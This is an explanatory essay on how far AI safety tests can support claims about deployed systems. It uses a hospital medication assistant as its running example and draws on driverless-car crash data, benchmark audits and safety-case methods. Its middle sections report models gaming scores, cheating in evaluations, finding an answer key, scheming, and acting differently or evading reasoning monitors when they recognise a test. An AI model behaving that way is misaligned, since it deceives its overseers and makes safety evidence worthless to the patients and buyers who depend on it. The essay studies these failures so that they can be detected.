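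An example with invented figures shows how such a forecast could work at the hospital. Suppose the worst question in a set of 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, and the worst in a set of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The worst question's probability rises tenfold each time the set grows tenfold. If this trend continues, the worst question among 100,000, which is 50 days of traffic, will have a probability of 1 in 100. The hospital would then have a warning about questions the vendor never asked, even though the assistant might have passed all 1,000 test questions.

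The extrapolation requires that future questions come from the same mix as the test questions, and that the dangerous extremes follow the pattern of the milder cases. A question about a drug released last month might not fit that pattern. Jones and colleagues also mention other research from 2024 in which the share of benchmark prompts that got a model to break its rules grew predictably with the number of attempts, so a forecast for patients who ask once would be too low for patients who keep rephrasing a question.

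The method also requires information that a buyer may not have. Without the model's internal probabilities, the hospital would have to repeat each question many times. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the hospital would have to ask it 10,000 times to expect even one. For 1,000 questions, that is 10 million answers, which would require an automated grader. The hospital could ask the vendor, which is in a better position to produce the forecast, to provide one. It could then check the forecast against its own first few months of use, which it couldn't do if it knew only that the model had passed.

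### Counting crashes on the road

Kalra and Paddock were sceptical about testing before release. Once a product is in wide use, exposure builds up much faster, and driverless taxis now provide some of the best evidence of this kind. Waymo, the largest company running them, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas:

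| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed research, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newer totals use the same method, but the company publishes them itself.

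A fair comparison takes several adjustments. Waymo's analysts take human crashes from police records and human mileage from state data, counting only passenger vehicles in the same counties. They exclude freeways from both the human and the Waymo figures. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary by neighbourhood. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of these go unreported, but make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

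They also count crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look about twice as dangerous as it is.

Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Although 3 is a small count, its 95% interval goes up to only about 9, which would still be a reduction of about 85%, treating the human rate as exact. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) states that, in general, a difference takes fewer miles to establish when it is larger or when the events are more frequent.

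Deaths are still too rare for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for one, which agrees with Kalra and Paddock's calculations. The company's mileage is just short of the 275 million miles in their table, a distance that would be enough only if no one had died.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so independent work is more convincing. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public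 roads with the automation switched on. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The independent study therefore supports the main conclusion, but the size of the benefit depends on the type of crash and the city.

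The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the study. Waymo did not drive on freeways during it, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Its cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer to the concern about empty cars, but assessing safety on freeways will require data from driving on them.

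Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The totals describe an average over several years of versions, so they can't be used to certify the version on the road today. Waymo says that these data are not meant to establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before each release, using other evidence and a safety case.

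### Why conversations are harder to count than miles

Calculating a failure rate requires a unit of exposure. For driverless taxis, the natural unit is the mile, which odometers record. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This comparison needs no mileage, but it cannot be used to estimate crash rates. Similarly, a list of an assistant's known mistakes cannot be turned into a failure rate if nobody knows how many conversations produced them.

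The hospital could easily count conversations, but counting failures would be harder. A crash leaves physical evidence, such as dented metal or a deployed airbag, and often a police report, and Waymo's sensors record even light contact. When an assistant gives a wrong dose, the conversation may end with the patient thanking it. If she falls ill four days later, she may blame her disease, and her doctor may never learn that she consulted an assistant. Even on the road, about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, according to IIHS.

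Human driving also provides a standard of comparison, based on decades of police records and mileage surveys. No similar record exists of how often pharmacists give dangerous advice over the phone. The hospital would have to measure this itself, and it would have the same difficulty noticing mistakes.

Low-speed bumps also provide useful evidence about vehicle safety. They are much more common than serious crashes, so a company can detect a change in their rate after relatively few miles. They are an imperfect guide to severe crashes, but both involve a vehicle failing to avoid something. But an assistant's small mistakes may be only weakly related to its dangerous ones. For example, it could always be right about whether to take tablets with food and still miss an interaction between two rarely used drugs.

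The variety of situations matters too. Traffic is an open context, but Waymo limits it by choosing its cities and roads, and none of its current cities gets much snow. A general assistant has no such limits, since one user may ask about a rash and the next about a tax return. A failure rate averaged over all these uses would not describe any particular one. The hospital's assistant handles a range of questions somewhere in between, and the hospital could narrow that range further by passing questions about pregnancy or children to a pharmacist.

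Suppose the hospital runs the assistant for 150 days and hears of no dangerous answers in 300,000 conversations. If it would have learned of every one, it could claim a rate below 1 in 100,000. If it would have learned of only one in ten, the upper bound is 3/(0.1 × 300,000), or 1 in 10,000, which is one dangerous answer every five days. Pharmacists could check a random 3,000 of the conversations, which would take 150 hours. They would catch far more of the dangerous answers in that sample, but if they found none, the hospital could rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000.

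## Behaviour under test: leaked items, gamed scores and models that recognise a test

Every limit that the hospital can put on the assistant's failure rate depends on its fourth premise, that the assistant treats a patient's question as it treated the vendor's. The premise can fail because the test questions were in the model's training data, because the vendor or the model worked towards the score instead of safety, or because the model recognised the test and acted differently. More testing helps with some of these problems and not with others:

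| What went wrong | What the hospital can no longer conclude | Would more questions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions leaked into the training data | The assistant would do as well on new questions | Yes, if they are new |
| The vendor or the model optimised for the score | A better score means a safer assistant | Not under the same scoring rule |
| The model recognised the test and acted differently | The assistant treats patients as it treated the test | Only if the model can't tell that they are a test |

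### Leaked questions and faulty marking

One of the best-documented cases of leakage involves SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of each problem and the unfixed code, and has to write the fix. Tests, which are small programs the model can't see, then check the result. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

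OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so they could reject a correct fix. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

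The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. But the 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Leakage, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which was the first to include the detail the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem in the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. The audit doesn't establish how many of those points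 came from leakage, but it makes a gain of that size hard to interpret.

SWE-bench Verified measures capability, so the hospital can't use its error rate to estimate that of a safety benchmark. But safety questions can leak in the same way, since any benchmark published online can end up in training data. A leaked safety question still has some value, because an assistant that has learned from it that someone on a blood thinner shouldn't take ibuprofen will probably tell a patient so too. But its answer is no longer much evidence of how it would handle other drugs, or a patient who mentions a drug by its brand name halfway through a long message.

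Suppose 400 of the vendor's 1,000 questions had leaked. The other 600 would still count, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%. That is up to 10 dangerous answers a day instead of 6. The vendor could restore the original limit by writing 400 new questions.

New questions can also be faulty. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and within eight months the best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks to be broken and a separate team of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

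Some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro were too lenient and passed incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agent review found it in only 4.1%. Leniency is the worse error in a safety test, because wrongly passing a dangerous answer exposes patients to it, while wrongly failing a good one only loses the vendor some time.

### When the score becomes the target

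Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Koyejo cites it to explain why people optimise for a score that is used to make decisions. Developers who train their models for the type of task in a benchmark can distort its rankings without cheating. The hospital could create the same incentive if its contract pays the vendor a bonus for a low rate of dangerous answers. The vendor could earn the bonus by having the assistant refer every difficult question to a pharmacist, even at night, when none is on duty.

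Models can also game a score themselves, which researchers call reward hacking. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model succeeds at half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

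METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
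| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the second interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

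More tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule to use. METR turned to other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but METR based little of this judgement on the measurement it had set out to make.

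Some models game their scores far more often than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays a TechCrunch report on tests by the startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time.

The 0.8% figure may be good news, but METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It took some comfort from how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see. There is some reason to apply the warning to GPT-6.2 Astra. In the model's system card (the developer's description of its tests and risks), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better,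 in some tests, at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. This doesn't show that Gray Swan missed anything, but it does mean that a low rate of detected gaming needs support from some other kind of evidence.

The hospital's assistant has fewer opportunities to cheat than a programming agent because it only answers questions. But if the vendor trained it with the same automated grader that later marked the test, it may have learned to do whatever that grader rewards, such as ending every answer with advice to see a doctor. Adding questions to the test would only produce more answers of that kind. The hospital's pharmacists could avoid the problem by grading a sample of answers under their own rules.

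### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) claims that the signs of a test have become one of the inputs that affect what a model does. The paper makes clear that this is not a claim that models are aware in any philosophical sense.

Researchers have looked for signs that models recognise tests, both in what the models write and in their internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect several results from Anthropic. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it was being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts. Using an interpretability method to examine internal activity, Anthropic found signs of recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions in coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that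 users had agreed to share. The 9% comes from a different evaluation, so the gap between stated and unstated recognition is uncertain, but searching transcripts alone would probably miss many cases.

A model that recognises a test can also game it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that some research questions looked like benchmark items, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

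A model can state that it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to vary recognition and observe what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI did this in a study of training models to scheme, or pursue hidden aims, less often. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became rarer after this training, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

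At least part of the improvement therefore came from recognising the test. How much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use is unknown, because a test with that reasoning suppressed still differs from real work in many other ways.

### How far behaviour in a test can differ from behaviour in use

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential for a behaviour as

D = rate in the test − rate in use

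They give an invented example in which a developer promises that a model will scheme in no more than 10% of cases. The test finds a rate of 5%, so the model appears to pass. But if other evidence suggests that recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, D is −20 and the rate in use is 25%. That is above the promised limit, even though nobody made a mistake in the test.

An average score can't reveal D, however many runs it includes. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test and never in use, and another behaves safely half the time in both. An evaluator who averages over an equal mix of test-like and ordinary settings will give both models 50%. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to score the two settings separately.

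For the hospital, suppose the assistant recognises a share r of the vendor's questions and always answers those safely. Only the remaining questions are evidence about its behaviour with patients, so the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If r is one half, the limit doubles from 6 dangerous answers a day to 12. If r is 1, there is no limit, even after another million questions of the same kind. The formula also assumes that the assistant recognises dangerous questions no more often than harmless ones, which is optimistic if the dangerous ones look like exam questions.

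Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, found that six models all did worse in a test than in real use. This is the opposite of the assumption so far, that models behave better when they recognise a test. The test measured whether programming agents respect warnings that they come across during a task, and the study compared the results with comparable decisions in real use. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

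The probable explanation is that the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Those that correctly thought it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. This gap makes sense, since an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then tested the explanation by changing what they told the models. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

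The comparison covers only six models and one kind of decision, and the researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly. But it measures the gap directly, which is rare, and it rules out a simple correction. The hospital can't just assume that the model did better in the vendor's test than it will in use and add a safety margin, because the hospital doesn't know the size of the gap or even its direction.

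Infobae also reports that the models' output identified the situation as an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. So models sometimes misidentify real use as a test. If the hospital's assistant did this, a patient could get behaviour that it otherwise shows only in tests, whether good or bad.

The rankings held up better than the scores, as they did with the photographs in ImageNet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, so a buyer could still use such a test to choose between two models.

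A model's behaviour can also change with the form of a test even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. This may matter more to the hospital than scheming does. The vendor tested its assistant with 1,000 questions, but a patient may say she is going to take two ibuprofen for her headache instead of asking whether she should.

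### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic now measures something closer to changed behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, which is in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

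cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how those choices changed. The model may have behaved better or worse in the 43% than it would have otherwise, and by a little or a lot. This is a fair complaint. The result is a reason to trust the audit less, but a reader can't tell how much less.

Anthropic has not changed its overall judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports the same rating for Mythos 5.2 and tentatively agrees with it. The rating could be right, since a company also has evidence from its own use of a model. But the audits support the rating less as the share of affected transcripts rises.

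OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports results similar to those of GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if models always scored better when they recognised a test, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that they sometimes score worse. Equal scores could therefore hide either an improvement or a decline in alignment.

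### What can restore confidence in a test

The standard remedy for leakage is to keep questions private and refresh them regularly. OpenAI wants more benchmarks in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, although it admits that this takes a lot of resources. The hospital could have its pharmacists write new questions before each major update and keep them from the vendor. It should reuse some of the old ones, or it won't know whether a change in the score came from the assistant or from the questions. A model can still recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions.

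A more direct check is to run the same test in two settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit in which the evaluator repeats a test under conditions like ordinary use, removes possible clues that it is a test one at a time, and then narrows the safety claim to fit the results. The hospital could rewrite the vendor's questions as messages from patients, with the misspellings and irrelevant details found in real ones. If the assistant then gave dangerous answers, the fourth premise would be false. If it gave none, it might still have recognised both versions as tests. Some tests have no realistic counterpart, and for those Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the claim about actual use undetermined.

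Evaluators can also build the whole test from real use. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI had models act as research assistants in an AI company and looked for sabotage. When asked to sort samples into tests and real use, the models did little better than chance on AISI's imitations of ordinary tasks. But the two models in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, could pick out the sabotage tests. An opportunity for sabotage is unusual, so it may look staged however realistic the details are. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

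OpenAI warns that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next, because better models detect inconsistencies that earlier ones missed. Even a replay of a genuine conversation can contain such inconsistencies if the evaluator has to invent the responses of the tools that the model uses. The hospital can avoid this problem more easily than a company testing agents, because its assistant uses little more than a database of medicines. The hospital can send real patients' messages, with their consent, through the actual system, and the assistant cannot tell a test message from a real one if the two are identical.

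Interpretability checks might reveal that a model recognises a test even if it never mentions this in its output, but they usually require access that only the developer has, so the hospital would have to ask the vendor for the results. The checks can also show that a model represents its situation as a test without showing that this representation affects its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues write that these techniques rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. If developers train a model against a published detection method, the signal it relies on may disappear while the behaviour stays the same.

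Monitoring in use avoids the gap between test and use by observing real conversations. But it begins only once patients are relying on the answers, and the hospital still has to notice the dangerous ones. Conditions can also change during use, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that compliance under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. So if a pharmacist checks the early answers, the hospital would have to keep sampling conversations after the pharmacist stops checking.

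## The assurance case: claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

The hospital now has one test result and a long list of conditions the result depends on. It can check some of these conditions itself and needs the vendor's help to check others, and a few may turn out to be false. An assurance case puts the result and its conditions into a single argument, so a reader can see which parts of the safety claim have support.

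### From nuclear licensing to oil platforms

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the next step to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument explaining how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe.

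The method spread after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that night-shift workers had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed one of its safety valves for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit them to the Health and Safety Executive for acceptance.

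Written safety cases can be so long that readers easily lose track of the argument. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York began to draw the argument as a diagram, using a notation that became Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Tim Kelly developed the notation further, and his 1998 doctoral thesis set out methods for building and maintaining the diagrams, and patterns that engineers could reuse.

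### Goals and checklists

A prescriptive rule specifies what an operator must do, such as inspecting a valve every six months. Inspectors can check compliance quickly, and every operator faces the same requirements. But an operator can follow every rule and still have a hazard that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the required outcome, and the operator has to identify the hazards of its own installation, choose the controls and explain why they are enough.

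A checklist for the hospital might include whether the vendor has run a safety benchmark with at least 1,000 questions. The hospital could tick the box and move on. If it were instead required to meet the goal of keeping patients from serious harm, it would have to explain why the benchmark questions are relevant to its own patients, what happens at night, and who acts when the vendor changes the model. This takes more work, and the regulator needs staff who can judge the explanation.

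A safety case should also cover the whole life of a system, from early design to retirement. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the reason to trust it. The hospital did not make the engineering decisions behind its assistant, so it depends on the vendor for that part of the case.

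### The parts of a case

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case to a legal case. A lawyer who presents fingerprints as evidence must also explain why they point to the defendant. An assurance case likewise needs both evidence and an argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about a particular thing that is either true or false. "The assistant is robust" is not a claim until someone defines "robust". Evidence is an item that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. Context specifies what a claim refers to, including the software version and the patients. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without proving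 it.

GSN and a second notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), represent these parts with different shapes:

| Part | Hospital example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant warns patients on blood thinners against ibuprofen | Goal, a rectangle | Claim, an oval |
| Argument | It warned them in every form of the question that patients are likely to use | Strategy, a parallelogram | Argument, a rounded rectangle |
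| Evidence | Pharmacists' grades for its answers | Solution, a circle | Evidence, a rectangle |
| Context | Adults who left this hospital with a prescription | Context, a box with rounded ends | Part of the claim's wording or a note |
| Assumption | The vendor won't change the model without notice | An oval marked "A" | A side claim, next to the argument |

In a GSN diagram, arrows run down from each claim to whatever supports it, so the reader starts with the conclusion. A small diamond under a box means that the writers still have to develop that part.

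### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case must define "acceptably safe". British health and safety law often requires organisations to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Courts have held since 1949 that an organisation may reject a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a filter that blocks excessive doses costs £20,000 a year and prevents harm that the hospital values at £15,000. The hospital should install it, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly disproportionate to it. It is harder to decide whether a pharmacist should read every answer before the patient does. At three minutes per conversation, checking 2,000 conversations a day would take 100 hours a day, or about £1.1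 million a year at £30 an hour. Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on how many dangerous answers the pharmacists would stop.

The law sets no fixed ratio between cost and benefit, so someone has to defend the judgement. Even a risk that meets ALARP can be unacceptable, because British regulators regard some risks as intolerable however much it would cost to reduce them. The hospital therefore needs an upper limit on harm as well as a list of the safeguards it considered and rejected.

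### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Goodenough and colleagues explain the three kinds with a man called Harry. He was born in Bermuda, so one might conclude that he is a British citizen. The same kinds of doubt apply to the vendor's result, if the hospital uses it to claim that no more than 0.3% of conversations contain a dangerous answer:

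| What it attacks | Name | Harry | The vendor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Rebutting | He gave up his citizenship | Another hospital found 20 dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations |
| The evidence | Undermining | He was really born in London | The graders passed some wrong doses |
| The step from evidence to claim | Undercutting | Both his parents were foreigners when he was born | Patients ask harder questions than the vendor did |

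Only the rebutting defeater makes the conclusion false. Harry could have become a citizen later even if his parents were foreigners, and the assistant could be excellent even if its graders were careless. The other hospital's findings would be a reason to fix the assistant or not buy it, whereas the grading mistakes would require regrading and the easy questions a different test.

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting the doubts eliminated. In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and the errors of interest show up whenever the faulty block runs. A successful test that runs three of the blocks therefore eliminates three of the four doubts. They write this confidence as 3/4 but insist that it doesn't mean 75%, because the fourth block could be the one most likely to fail. More tests of the same three blocks would leave the figure at 3/4. Similarly, testing an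 AI on another 1,000 questions about common painkillers would not remove any doubt about its answers on insulin.

The count is useful for this reason, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one, and an analyst can change it by splitting one doubt into several. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) holds that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

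### Assurance 2.0

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. Bloomfield and Rushby designed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, partly to counter this confirmation bias.

They want each step of reasoning to be deductive where possible, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. The argument "The assistant controls these four hazards, so it is safe" is not deductive, because there might be a fifth. Adding a side claim that the list contains every serious hazard makes it deductive. The side claim needs its own evidence, and if the hospital has none, readers of the case can see the gap.

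They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this, which they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence and below 0 for evidence against the claim.

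Suppose the hospital claims that the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. An assistant that good would pass the vendor's test about 99% of the time. One that failed once in 1,000 conversations would still pass about 37% of the time, so a pass scores 0.46 as evidence for the better assistant over the worse one. An assistant that failed twice in 100,000 conversations would pass 98% of the time, so a pass scores only 0.005 as evidence for the claimed rate over that one. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact numbers, but they consider it essential to compare the claim with its opposite.

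Finally, developers have to search for defeaters and record what they did about each one. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates the doubt, the software treats that part as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the case.

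If the investigation confirms the doubt, the developers have to change the case or the system or, if the problem is small enough, explicitly accept it as a residual risk. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the record stays in the case for the next reviewer who has the same worry. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

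Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going further and asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job, since it needs only one strong defeater. Several notations, including GSN, now have symbols for defeaters, but specialists still disagree about how much confidence a resolved defeater should add (*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024).

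### From hazards to test requirements

Engineers who follow AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components, start with the harm they want to prevent, whereas benchmark developers often start with questions that are available or easy to grade. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

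One of their examples is a self-driving car approaching a crossing:

| Stage of the reasoning | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to notice a pedestrian |
| What the detection component must do | From 50 metres away, find the pedestrians on or near the crossing and place them correctly |
| What the model must do | Draw a box around each person that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than necessary |
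| Performance to test | Locate the person to within 5 pixels and detect anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Robustness to test | Do this in all the expected lighting and whatever the person's pose |

The numbers are illustrative, and a real case would have to justify them. An accuracy of 0.93 would be alarming if the car had only one chance to see each pedestrian. But the table shows why each test exists. For instance, if the car will operate at night, daytime photographs can't satisfy the last row.

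Hawkins and colleagues insist that the requirements cover outputs that affect safety, not just general performance, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30. The data need requirements too. A DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure was impressively accurate, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, so the results might not hold for women.

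The NHS's 2023 *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS to medicine. It recommends involving clinicians in identifying hazards, since engineers alone are likely to miss some. It lists one technique that uses prompts such as "omission", "incorrect" and "late". For the assistant, "omission" could mean not telling a patient to call an ambulance, "incorrect" could mean giving a wrong dose, and "late" could mean that a question waits all night for a pharmacist.

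Suppose the hospital's pharmacists list 50 serious drug interactions. To address the hazard of a missed interaction, the hospital could require the assistant to warn about each one whether the patient uses a brand name or a generic one, asks a question or states a plan, and mentions the second drug at once or later in the conversation. Testing every version of each interaction takes 50 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 400, cases. The eight versions of each interaction are closely related, so the test can't provide a precise failure rate, but it ensures that every interaction on the list is tested.

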